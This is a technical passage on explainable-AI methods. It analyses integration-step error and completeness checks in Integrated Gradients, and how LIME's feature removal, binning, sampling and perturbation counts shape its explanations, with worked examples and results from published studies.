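On a smooth function, the choice of integration rule strongly affects accuracy. For $F(x) = x^3$ with baseline 0 and input 1, the true attribution is 1. With five points, the right-endpoint rule gives 1.32 and the midpoint rule gives 0.99. Gauss–Legendre gives exactly 1 with two points.

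Networks built from ReLUs are not smooth, because the gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. The saturated function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has one such bend, at $x = 1$. With baseline 0 and input 2, five right-endpoint samples fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. The table compares three rules for inputs of 2 and 3, both of which have a true attribution of 1. It uses a gradient of 0 at the bend, as most deep-learning libraries do.

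| m | Right-endpoint, input 2 | Midpoint, input 2 | Gauss–Legendre, input 2 | Right-endpoint, input 3 | Midpoint, input 3 | Gauss–Legendre, input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The perfect scores for an input of 2 are a coincidence, because the bend is exactly halfway along the path and an even number of symmetric points puts half on each side. With an input of 3, the bend is a third of the way along, and the more sophisticated rules lose most of their advantage. When the gradient jumps, the error of all three rules shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$.

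Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the error on real networks by computing the integral exactly. A ReLU network's gradient changes only at certain points along the path, so their program finds those points and computes one gradient for each piece between them. On three CIFAR10 image classifiers, the exact method needed an average of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 gradients per image. To get within 5% of the exact attributions, the right-endpoint rule needed an average of 139, 148 and 278 points, and the trapezoidal rule needed 92, 92 and 223, excluding images that needed more than 1,000 points. For each network, the trapezoidal rule was less accurate than the right-endpoint rule on some images, so choosing a rule does not remove the need to check the error.

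### Spending the steps where the gradient changes

Evenly spaced points are inefficient when most of the change in the model's output happens on a short stretch of the path. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) gives an example from InceptionV3, an image classifier. A quarter of the way from a black image to the photograph, the probability of the correct class had reached 0.83, close to its final value of 0.89. Even spacing would put three quarters of the points on the rest of the path, where the probability rose by only 0.06.

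The saturated function behaves the same way if the input is 20, because the bend is then 5% of the way along the path. Only two of the 50 right-endpoint samples fall before the bend, which gives an attribution of 0.8. Gauss–Legendre places seven of its 50 points before the bend and gives about 1.00. It also places seven in the last 5% of the path, where the gradient is zero, because its spacing doesn't depend on the model.

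Bhat and Raychowdhury's method adapts the step spacing to each image. It divides the path into a few equal intervals, computes the output at their boundaries, and gives each interval a share of the steps proportional to the square root of the change in output across it. Shares proportional to the change itself left almost no steps for intervals where the output changed little. The method needed 2.7 times fewer steps than even spacing to reach a completeness gap of 0.02, and 3.6 times fewer to reach 0.005. Using more than eight intervals made the results worse.

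Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, instead choose one set of points for each model. They start from an approximate upper bound on the error of a left-endpoint sum:

$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \big|g'(\alpha_k)\big|\,(\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)^2$$

Here $g'$ is the rate at which the gradient changes along the path. A wide interval does little harm where the gradient is steady and a lot where it changes quickly. Swain and Singhi estimated this rate from 200 photographs, found the points that minimise the bound, and reused them for about 40,000 others. On InceptionV3 with a black baseline, the gradient changed fastest about a tenth of the way along, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. These were the completeness gaps as a share of the total change in output:

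| Spacing | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| Optimised | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |

The advantage of uneven spacing is large with 16 points and practically gone by 128. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also reports that its adaptive sampling has only a minor effect on ordinary Integrated Gradients, although it helps the variant it was designed for. Uneven spacing is therefore most useful when only a few steps are practical.

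Concentrating integration steps where the model's output changes most may improve the accuracy of the sum of the attributions more than that of the individual scores. Bhat and Raychowdhury's method uses few steps where the output is steady, but individual pixels can keep gaining and losing attribution there, as in the photograph that Kapishnikov and colleagues studied. Neither Bhat and Raychowdhury nor Swain and Singhi compare individual attributions with exact ones.

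Some networks need only one integration step because their gradient is constant along the path. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, remove the bias from every layer of a ReLU network. Scaling the input by a positive factor $\alpha$ then scales every internal signal by $\alpha$ and switches no ReLU on or off, so $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$. One gradient therefore gives the exact attribution, $x_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, but only with a zero baseline and only for the class score before the softmax. Removing the biases lowered the top-5 ImageNet accuracy of three networks by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

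### Published step counts

Most of the early evidence on step counts comes from image models. Arras, Osman and Samek explained a network that answers questions about pictures of simple 3D shapes (*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, 2020), and Hesse and colleagues tested AlexNet, an older image classifier. Wang and Atanasova tried nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, 2025). Achara, Sultana and colleagues explained a 3-billion-parameter language model's uncertainty about an answer (*XU-RS*, 2026). *GNN-VIEW* (2026) covers a graph-based weather model.

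| Model | Steps | Test of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Various networks (Sundararajan and colleagues) | 20 to 300 | Within 5% |
| Translation network (Sundararajan and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 | Completeness check advised; no separate tolerance |
| Relation Network (Arras and colleagues) | 300 to 30,000 tried for each image | Completeness gap below 1% |
| AlexNet (Hesse and colleagues) | 128 | Small average difference from a 300-step result |
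| Falcon3-7B, Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B (Wang and Atanasova) | About 500 | Completeness gap stopped falling noticeably |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Wang and Atanasova) | 1,000 | Same |
| SmolLM3-3B (Achara and colleagues) | 512 for 123 reference texts; 2,048 for five | Average gap at most 0.01, largest at most 0.05 |
| Weather model (*GNN-VIEW*) | 8 | Completeness gap; agreement between m and 2m steps |

Model size alone doesn't explain these step counts. The weather model needed only 8 steps, while Qwen needed twice as many as three language models of similar size. Wang and Atanasova tentatively attribute Qwen's higher count to its architecture. The number of steps needed also depends on the baseline. Achara and colleagues averaged one explanation over 128 reference texts and used four times as many points on each of five paths as on each of the others. The explanation took 73,216 gradient computations,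 not counting the preliminary runs.

Captum's default of 50 steps and the 20 that Liu and colleagues used are far lower than the newer counts. This difference is a good reason to check results computed with so few steps, but it doesn't prove that they are inaccurate.

The tests behind the table also differ in strictness. Hesse and colleagues compared their results against a 300-step reference because Sundararajan and colleagues had reported 300 as the upper end of the usual range, but this comparison cannot reveal errors in the reference. Arras and colleagues discarded images whose gap stayed above 1%, so their results exclude the hardest cases. Wang and Atanasova relied on the completeness gap alone, but their method then takes the absolute value of each token's attribution. Errors with opposite signs can cancel in the gap and still distort the absolute values.

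### What the completeness check can miss

The usual check on the number of steps is the completeness gap, the amount by which the computed attributions miss the change in output. Let $e_i$ be the numerical error in feature $i$'s attribution. Since the exact attributions have the right total, the completeness gap is the size of the sum of the errors:

$$\text{gap} = \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\Big| \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i|$$

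If the function meets the conditions for completeness, a large gap proves that the attributions are wrong, but a small gap can still occur when large errors in individual features nearly cancel. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error of the path integral and uses this to justify the gap as a measure of accuracy. The theorem is correct, but it applies to the integral for all features added together, not to the error in each feature's attribution.

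The function $F(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1) - f(x_2)$, where $f$ is the saturated function, has true attributions of (1, −1) when both inputs are 2 and both baseline values are 0. One right-endpoint step computes the gradient at the input, where both curves are flat, and returns (0, 0). These attributions sum to 0, and the output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so the gap is 0 and the check passes. Five steps give (0.8, −0.8) and 20 give (0.9, −0.9). In this example the check passes for every $m$, regardless of the error in the attributions.

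The same failure occurs in trained networks. For each CIFAR10 test image, Sotoudeh and Thakur found a step count at which the attributions added up to approximately the right total, then compared those attributions with the exact ones. The average relative errors for the three networks were 25%, 24% and 45%.

Measuring the gap as a percentage can also mislead when the model gives nearly the same output for the input and the baseline, because the denominator is then close to zero and even a trivial gap can look large. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) avoids this by adding up the absolute gaps across a dataset and dividing by the sum of the absolute output changes. For a single prediction, reporting the gap in the units of the model's output is simpler.

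Some methods are designed so that the gap is always zero. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides a language model's output probability among its layers. It credits each step with the observed change in output instead of the change predicted by the gradient. These changes always add up to the total, even with one step, and the paper concludes that the number of steps no longer affects accuracy. That is true of a layer's total contribution, but using the same method to split credit among input features would keep the gap at zero even if the split was inaccurate.

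### Doubling the steps

A better routine is to compute the attributions with $m$ steps and again with $2m$, then compare the individual scores as well as the totals. If any score that matters has changed noticeably, the user doubles $m$ again. In the example with two saturated functions, going from 20 to 40 steps changes the result from (0.9, −0.9) to (0.95, −0.95). The gap is zero both times, but the change of 0.05 in each score reveals the error. When the error is proportional to $1/m$, this change also equals the error remaining at $2m$ steps.

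With the right-endpoint rule, every point in the first run is also a point in the second, so software that stores the first sum has to compute only $m$ new gradients for the comparison. The midpoint and Gauss–Legendre rules require a full second run.

*Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) uses both kinds of check to explain predictions about porous crystals. The completeness gap must be at most 5%, and a score counts as stable if doubling the steps changes it by at most 5% plus a tiny fixed allowance, which keeps scores close to zero from failing because of a negligible change. For one of the paper's two networks, 96.4% of materials met the completeness requirement at 256 steps and 99.2% at 512.

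If anyone will read the scores as amounts, comparing only the feature rankings is not enough. Achara and colleagues estimated attributions from random points on the path and then increased the number of samples. With a zero-embedding baseline, the median correlation between the token rankings was 0.98, yet the attributions missed their required total by a median of 0.64, for an output between 0 and 1. That could be accurate enough for finding the five most important words, but not for measuring how much each word contributed. When an explanation averages over several baselines, Achara and colleagues also check the error in the total for each one separately, so that the errors cannot cancel.

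Doubling can also fail. In the example with two saturated functions, one step and two steps both give (0, 0), because the only new point in the second run lands exactly on the bend. Starting with at least a few dozen steps and doubling twice makes this less likely. Sotoudeh and Thakur found similar coincidences in their networks, where five samples could be very accurate while four or six were poor. They counted a result as accurate only if it stayed within 5% for up to five more samples.

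### Differences that remain

Using more steps reduces numerical error but not the differences caused by the choice of baseline or path. If two people get different attributions for the same prediction, they can both increase $m$ until their attributions stop changing. Any difference that remains comes from their choice of baseline or path, and the rest was numerical error.

Arras and colleagues kept only images with a completeness gap below 1%, but their results still depended heavily on the baseline. The share of attribution that fell on the object each question was about averaged 0.71 with a baseline of the training images' mean colour and 0.27 with a black one. Part of this difference follows from the formula, because the images' grey background is close to the mean colour and so gets almost no attribution with the mean baseline.

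For adaptive paths, changing $m$ may also change the path. Swain and Singhi point out that Guided Integrated Gradients chooses its path as it goes, so the path depends on the number and position of the points. In their experiment, the method's relative completeness gap fell only from 79% at 16 points to 61% at 128.

In language models, a path from the zero baseline can distort attributions even when the integration is accurate. Liu and colleagues found that gradients were large close to the zero vectors, where the inputs are unlike any real text, and that this part of the path dominated the integral. In one example, the early words of a passage received so much attribution that they obscured "Columbia", the word that determined the meaning. More steps near the baseline would measure those gradients more precisely, but the early words' scores would still be inflated.

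## What LIME removes and what it puts in its place

A model needs a complete input, so LIME has to decide what the input looks like without a feature. Integrated Gradients makes the same choice through its baseline, but LIME has no setting by that name. The LIME package deletes words from texts, paints over patches of images, and replaces table entries with other values based on the training data. These choices change what the coefficients mean, even when the perturbation count is large.

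### Deleting words

For text, LIME treats each distinct word as one on-off feature. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* explains that the package first chooses how many distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then deletes every occurrence of each word it picks. In the review "not good at first, but good by the end", the word "good" therefore gets a single coefficient, although its first use is negative and its second is positive.

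LIME deletes words without replacing them, so the model receives a shorter text. In the setup that the paper analyses, each document's TF-IDF values are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, so removing some words raises the values of the others. For a linear model, this makes LIME's coefficient for a word about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient and the word's TF-IDF value. Without the rescaling, the factor would be about 1. The 1.36 factor is roughly the same for every word, so the rescaling doesn't change how LIME ranks the words.

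The theory also suggests that LIME behaves well on simple decision trees. In the paper's example, a model outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". The theory predicts that LIME will give these three words large positive coefficients and all other words coefficients close to zero. In 100 runs on a restaurant review, the package's results matched this prediction.

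LIME only deletes words, so it can't measure the effect of a word missing from the original text. If a spam filter flags a message because it doesn't mention the recipient's name, no coefficient will show this.

### Cutting an image into patches

For images, the features are superpixels. The package finds them with quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels close in both colour and position. In the experiments in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), it produced about 60 superpixels per photograph. For each perturbed sample, the package independently removes each superpixel with probability one half. With 60 superpixels, about 99% of samples have between 20 and 40 of them missing, so the surrogate is fitted almost entirely to images that have lost at least a third of their superpixels.

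The way the superpixels divide an object affects the size of the coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui show this with a model that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are bright, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that LIME replaces removed superpixels with black. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, and all samples have about equal weight, each gets roughly

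$$\frac{1}{2^{\,p-1}}$$

The model outputs 1 only when all $p$ superpixels are present. When a given superpixel is present, the other $p-1$ are all present with probability $1/2^{p-1}$, and when it is missing, the output is always 0. With five superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 0.06 and the total is 0.31, although the model and the picture haven't changed. A superpixel that contains a single pixel of the shape gets the same coefficient as one that contains most of it.

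### A patch in its own average colour

In the 2016 paper, removed superpixels turn grey, but the LIME package fills each one with its average colour unless the user sets a colour. Users could easily miss this, because the package's documentation describes the relevant setting, `hide_color`, only as "TODO". Another option, `hide_rest`, does turn parts of the image grey, but only when displaying a finished explanation.

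Garreau and Mardaoui work out the effect for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value $\xi_u$ by a coefficient $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results. If $\bar{\xi}_u$ is the value that replaces the pixel, LIME's coefficient for superpixel $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the superpixel. In a flat-coloured superpixel, every pixel already equals the average, so every difference is zero and so is the coefficient. The same thing happens with more complicated models. If a patch looks the same after its "removal", the model's output can't change, and the coefficient is close to zero however much the prediction depends on the patch.

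Take the strip of three black pixels and three bright ones (0.9) from the comparison of baselines, with a model that adds up their brightness. If each half is one superpixel, the coefficients are:

| Replacement | Black half | Bright half |
|---|---|---|
| Own average colour | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 2.7 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −1.5 | 1.2 |

If a model weights all the pixels in a superpixel equally, LIME gives that superpixel a coefficient of zero however textured it is, because the pixels' differences from their average add up to zero. When LIME replaces superpixels with their averages, it can measure only the model's response to detail within them, and quickshift chooses superpixels with little detail.

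Chaves, in *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, searched for photographs on which the default fails. Chaves picked about 100 that looked vulnerable from 5,500 ImageNet pictures, and an automatic search added 300 more that changed least when every superpixel took its average colour. LIME clearly missed the main object in 12 of them. That is few for a set chosen to contain failures, so complete failure may be uncommon.

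One of the 12 images shows a tarantula that fits inside a single superpixel. Filling this superpixel with its average colour left a black, spider-shaped blob, and "tarantula" was still the InceptionV3 network's fourth-ranked prediction. When Chaves used the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels instead, no kind of spider remained in the top five.

Chaves then ran LIME on the 12 pictures with other replacements. A background colour picked by hand gave a good explanation for 11, and the average colour of the whole picture for nine. The median colour of the superpixels along the picture's edge improved on the default for 11. The hand-picked colour and the edge median both failed only on a picture of a sticking plaster, since a plaster looks like a plaster in any colour. Chaves had chosen the pictures because the default failed on them, so we can't conclude from these counts that another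 replacement is better in general.

Other LIME implementations fill removed regions differently. DEEL's Xplique library uses mid-grey by default for colour images, while the page for Euranova's *lime* module describes setting the regions to zero, as Captum does. Two people can therefore apply LIME to the same photograph and model, with the same superpixels, and get different explanations.

### The replacement image as a baseline

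The formula for a linear model contains the factor $\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u$, which is the same as $x_i - x'_i$ in Integrated Gradients. For such a model, a superpixel's LIME coefficient equals the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients attributions when the baseline is the fully replaced image. The objections to baselines therefore apply to LIME's replacements too. The package's default replacement acts like a heavily blurred baseline and hides flat areas of every colour, including the killer whale's black skin.

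Garreau and Mardaoui tested how far the connection extends to neural networks. They compared the five superpixels with the highest LIME coefficients to the five with the highest summed Integrated Gradients attributions, using 20 integration steps. Their measure of overlap is 1 for identical lists and averages about 0.05 for a random choice. It was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a 12-layer one, both classifying small images. On larger photographs it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, so the two lists typically shared two or three superpixels out of five. The coefficients themselves differed considerably. On a large network, then, the shared baseline brings the two methods closer without making them interchangeable.

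### Table columns as bins

A column of a table has no obvious "off" position, since every applicant has some age and some income. The package creates one by dividing each numerical column into bins. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse this default procedure:

1. Divide each column at its quartiles, so that each of four bins contains a quarter of the training data.
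2. For each perturbed sample, pick a bin for every column at random, independently of the other columns, and draw a value from within it.
3. Record a 1 for each column in which the sample falls in the same bin as the input, and a 0 for the others.
4. Query the model on the drawn values, and fit the surrogate to the ones and zeros.

For a categorical column, such as occupation, the package samples a category according to its frequency in the training data and records a 1 if it matches the input's category. "Absent" therefore means "some other value", and the coefficient compares the input's bin or category with all the others.

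Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients settle on values given by an explicit formula as the number of samples grows. With the package's default weights, and leaving aside the small regression penalty and feature selection, it amounts to a difference between two weighted averages:

$$\beta_j = \text{average output in the input's bin} - \text{average output in the other bins}$$

The exact value of the input doesn't appear in this formula. The prediction being explained is only one of the 5,000 samples used in the fit. Two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, but moving an input across a bin edge can change its explanation substantially.

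Suppose that a column's values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the model's output rises by 0.01 for each unit. LIME's coefficients are then:

| Input's bin | Average value in the bin | Average value in the other bins | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 12.5 | 62.5 | −0.50 |
| 25–50 | 37.5 | 54.2 | −0.17 |
| 50–75 | 62.5 | 45.8 | 0.17 |
| 75–100 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 0.50 |

Inputs of 26 and 49 get the same coefficient, but moving from 49 to 51 changes it from −0.17 to 0.17. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 50 would give −0.01 at 49 and 0.01 at 51. A user comparing LIME's explanations for two nearly identical applicants could easily mistake the jump for a change in the model's behaviour.

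The number of bins also affects the coefficient. With five bins, an input between 40 and 60 falls in the middle one. That bin's average is 50, as is the average of the other four, so the coefficient is zero even though the output depends on the column. Garreau and von Luxburg found this kind of cancellation when they used five bins instead of four. An even number of bins avoids it for a symmetric column like this one, but in a skewed column, one bin's average can still match that of the others.

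Their results for linear models are otherwise favourable. LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and a column that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero. For decision trees and other models that divide the inputs into boxes and give each box a constant output, however, they found artefacts in LIME's explanations that can mislead. These artefacts depend on how the model's boxes line up with LIME's bins.

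A tree might output 1 when the value in the same column is above 70, and 0 otherwise. An input of 72 gets an output of 1 and falls in the 50–75 bin. Only a fifth of the values in that bin are above 70 (assuming LIME draws evenly within a bin), so the average output there is 0.2. The average across the other three bins is 0.33, because the top bin always gives 1 and the two lower ones always give 0. The coefficient is 0.2 − 0.33 = −0.13, so LIME's explanation shows this column lowering the score, even though the column is the only reason the score is 1. An input of 60 gets the same coefficient, although its output is 0. If the tree's threshold were 50, at the edge of a bin, the coefficient for an input of 72 would be 0.67, which has the correct sign.

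The package returns the surrogate's own prediction for the input, which can reveal this error. Here the surrogate would predict 0.2, while the model outputs 1. A user can also switch off the bins so that the surrogate works with the numbers themselves. The package then draws each numerical column from a normal distribution centred on the column's average in the training data, unless the user changes another setting to centre it on the input.

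### Combinations that never occur

LIME breaks the links between columns when it draws each one independently. Adult, a common test dataset of US census records, has one column for marital status and another for a person's relationship to others in the household, so independent sampling can produce a record of a husband who has never married. The model still returns a prediction for that record, but its training gives no reason to trust it, and LIME fits the surrogate to that prediction along with the others.

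How serious this is depends on how strongly the features are correlated. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to breast tumour records and tested the resulting samples with a detector that flags about 10% of real records as unusual. A tumour's average radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. The detector flagged 66.4% of the samples when the noise in these two columns was independent, and 11.7% when the noise preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are weakly related, it flagged 7.5% with independent noise and 7.3% with noise that preserved the correlation.

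Samples that preserve correlations can still be impossible. In another test, Burger added noise to five numerical columns of Adult, and 72.9% of the samples broke a physical rule, usually because they had a negative capital gain or loss. When the noise preserved the correlations, the share was 73.2%. For someone with neither a gain nor a loss, symmetric noise makes each figure negative half the time, so at least one is negative in about three quarters of samples. This test used simple noise generators, not LIME's own sampling.

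### An experiment on census data

Burger also tested LIME's own sampling on the Adult dataset, explaining 250 random forest predictions, 25 from each of ten random splits of the data, using six columns: age, working hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and relationship. For each prediction, Burger fitted several surrogates. One used samples that LIME drew in its usual way, with binning turned off. Another used joint sampling, which draws complete records from the 150 training examples nearest to the input. Others used those nearby records with columns shuffled to break the links between columns.

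| Samples | Flagged as unusual | Top feature differs from joint sampling | Squared error on nearby real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint sampling | 4.20% | – | 0.0064 |
| Joint sampling, drawn again | 4.23% | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Nearby records, all columns shuffled | 4.81% | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampling | 35.90% | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

The same detector flagged 10.10% of real records that Burger had set aside. That is a fairer benchmark for LIME's 35.90% than the 4.20% for joint sampling, because joint sampling stays close to typical records. The detector still flagged LIME's samples more than three times as often as real records. Only 0.2% of LIME's samples were physically impossible.

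The top feature changed in 90.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% from a second draw, so chance explains little of the change. But this measures sensitivity and doesn't show which explanation was right. LIME's surrogates also matched the forest less well, but Burger measured this on the 50 nearest real records, which favours a surrogate trained on nearby records.

Burger warns that the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause. LIME's samples ignored the links between columns, but they also differed from the joint samples in their spread, source population and range of values. In the shuffled version, breaking all the links among nearby records barely raised the share of unusual samples and changed the top feature in 20.4% of cases. This suggests that much of LIME's difference came from sampling the whole population instead of the input's neighbours. The result doesn't rule out independent sampling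 as a cause, because there may be few strong links to break among 150 similar people.

### Sampling from the data

The LIME package's to-do list, in the copy on uithub, asks for alternatives to bins and for better sampling of tables, including conditional sampling, in which the value drawn for one column depends on the others. Several researchers have built versions of LIME along these lines. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, describe three for tables, and Chaves tests one for images called LIME-G:

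| Method | Source of the samples | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| DLIME | Real records near the input, found by clustering the training data | The user has the training data, and it contains enough similar records |
| AutoLIME | An autoencoder, a network that compresses records and rebuilds them; the method alters the compressed version | The autoencoder has learned what real records look like |
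| CALIME | Synthetic records that respect causal links between columns | A reference dataset exists, and the causal links inferred from it are right |
| LIME-G | An inpainting model, which fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings | The filling doesn't put the removed object back |

LIME's main attraction is that it needs only a model to query, and these methods lose part of that advantage. They also work least well for unusual inputs, which people may especially want explained, because a rare applicant has few real neighbours and a generative model has seen few similar examples.

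Realistic samples can also make it harder to tell features apart. Suppose a tumour model uses only the radius, and the perimeter is exactly proportional to the radius in every sample. A surrogate could then fit equally well whether it credits the radius, the perimeter or any mixture of the two. Ridge regression on standardised columns would split the credit evenly, so the perimeter would get half even though the model never uses it. Independent sampling avoids this by testing unrealistic tumours whose perimeter is not proportional to their radius. LIME's ordinary samples may therefore be preferable for learning what the model computes, but there is a reason to prefer realistic ones when the question is how it behaves on real patients. Burger accepts that unrealistic samples can be useful, for instance in testing robustness, but objects to using them without saying so in an explanation that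 is supposed to be about plausible records.

Khadka and colleagues' method, ABLE, draws its samples without training data. It adds noise to the input, then searches for the smallest change that makes the model switch its decision and another small change that switches it back. The resulting pairs of points lie on either side of the decision boundary, and ABLE fits a linear classifier to them. In tests on six datasets and three kinds of network, it imitated the model more accurately than LIME and three LIME variants in 16 of 18 combinations, although the tests included four versions of ABLE. The search does not keep the points realistic, and the result describes the nearest boundary, which may be far from the input.

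Better sampling also leaves one of LIME's problems unsolved. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that LIME can credit irrelevant features even when all the features are independent, so that independent sampling breaks no links between them. The paper uses a model that switches between two formulas, as a bank's model might if it scored employees on their salary and self-employed people on their turnover. An employee's score doesn't depend on turnover, but some of the perturbed samples change the employee to self-employed, and turnover affects the scores of those samples, so LIME gives it a coefficient. Amoukou and Brunel regard this as an error because they think a local explanation should cover only the formula that produced the prediction. LIME's defenders could answer that the explanation is meant to cover changes such as becoming self-employed. The dispute would then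 be about how far the neighbourhood should extend.

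## How many perturbed samples LIME needs

LIME normally queries the model on only a small random sample of the possible altered copies of the input. Its coefficients are therefore estimates that vary slightly between runs. More samples reduce this error, just as more integration steps reduce the error in Integrated Gradients, but halving it takes four times as many samples. Whether the default number is enough depends on how well the surrogate fits the model and how close the features' effects are to each other.

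### Why two runs differ

The two-word film review had only four versions, so LIME could use them all. A photograph cut into 60 superpixels has about $10^{18}$ versions. The LIME package draws 1,000 of them by default, and a different random seed produces a different sample.

The choice of samples would hardly matter if the model's output were exactly a weighted sum of the features present, because any sufficiently varied set of samples would then give the same coefficients. Otherwise, each output differs from the surrogate's by an amount called the residual. If the samples that contain a superpixel happen to have higher residuals than those without it, the regression attributes the difference to that superpixel. The residuals also include the effects of features that LIME leaves out of the explanation, such as the other 50 superpixels when it keeps ten out of 60.

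The standard error of a coefficient is the typical size of this chance variation. If each feature is present in half of the samples, independently of the others, and the samples have nearly equal weights, it is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}(\beta_j) \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{N \times \tfrac{1}{4}}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the residuals and ¼ is the variance of a feature that is on half the time. With $s = 0.2$, the standard error is about 0.013 for 1,000 samples and 0.006 for 5,000. For a table column divided at its quartiles it is about 15% larger, because the input's bin comes up in only a quarter of the samples.

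Errors of this size matter little for a coefficient of 0.3, but they are a problem when two features have similar true effects, such as 0.03 and 0.02. The standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one estimate. With 1,000 samples, it is about 0.018, which is larger than the true difference of 0.01.

| Perturbation count, N | Standard error of each coefficient | Runs that rank the two features in the wrong order | Runs that give the weaker feature a negative coefficient |
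|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.080 | 46% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.040 | 43% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 29% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.003 | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |

The first row is Captum's default, which gives a nearly random order. Two people who each run LIME once would disagree about the order in 41% of cases at 1,000 samples and still in 19% at 5,000.

A user can calculate the residual standard deviation from the $R^2$ score that the LIME package returns. If the model's outputs on the samples have a standard deviation of 0.3 and $R^2$ is 0.56, the residual standard deviation is $0.3 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.56}$, or about 0.2. Running LIME again with another seed is a simpler check, and the coefficients from the runs can be averaged. The average of ten runs of 1,000 samples is about as accurate as one run of 10,000, provided every run uses the same features.

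### What happens in repeated runs

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights samples by their proximity to the input. The weights reduce the influence of distant samples, which the surrogate may fit badly, but the sampling is still random, and a narrow kernel leaves fewer samples with much weight.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, tested whether LIME gives consistent explanations, using a standard collection of 569 breast tumour records with 30 features. They trained a random forest of 500 trees, picked one record at random and used LIME to explain its prediction 100 times, with 1,000 perturbed samples and five features in each explanation. Only three features appeared in every explanation, and their order varied between runs. In a further 20 runs, 61% of the pairs of runs ranked the same feature first.

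That record seems to have been harder than most. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on 50 tumour records, pairs of runs agreed on the top feature 90% of the time on average. For their other dataset, they trained a recurrent neural network to predict sepsis from 25 measurements taken at each of 24 time points, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. Agreement there averaged only 54% across 50 patients.

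The type of model also mattered. For one tumour record and a support vector machine, every pair of runs agreed on the top feature, but the top five overlapped very little. So the 2016 claim holds in some cases and fails badly in others, and nobody can tell which from the perturbation count alone. These tests used 1,000 samples. The package draws 5,000 by default for tabular data, so users who keep that setting should see less variation than Zhou and colleagues did.

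### How selecting features magnifies small differences

When an explanation shows only five features, a small difference between estimates can determine which features appear. If the fifth and sixth features have estimated effects of 0.020 and 0.019, the explanation includes the first and omits the second. A slightly different set of perturbed samples can reverse their order, so that one feature replaces the other even though the estimates barely changed.

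Lasso, which the original version of LIME uses to select features, makes this worse. It starts with a penalty so strong that every coefficient is zero, then relaxes the penalty so that features enter one at a time. The next feature to enter is the one most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the current fit doesn't explain. Early on, that part contains the effects of most other features, and chance correlations with those effects can cause the wrong feature to enter first.

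Zhou and colleagues show this with a model that has no noise at all:

$$t = x_1 + 0.75\,x_2 + 0.7\,x_3$$

The three features are independent and normally distributed. Ordinary least squares with all three would recover the coefficients exactly in every run. But when Zhou and colleagues ran lasso on 1,000 samples, $x_3$ entered before $x_2$ about 20% of the time. Two independent features typically have a chance correlation of about 0.03 in a sample of that size, not much less than the 0.05 gap between the coefficients of $x_2$ and $x_3$.

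The current LIME package still applies the cut-off, although it no longer uses lasso by default. A user with enough samples can avoid the cut-off by fitting all the features and hiding those with small weights only when displaying the result.

### What theory guarantees

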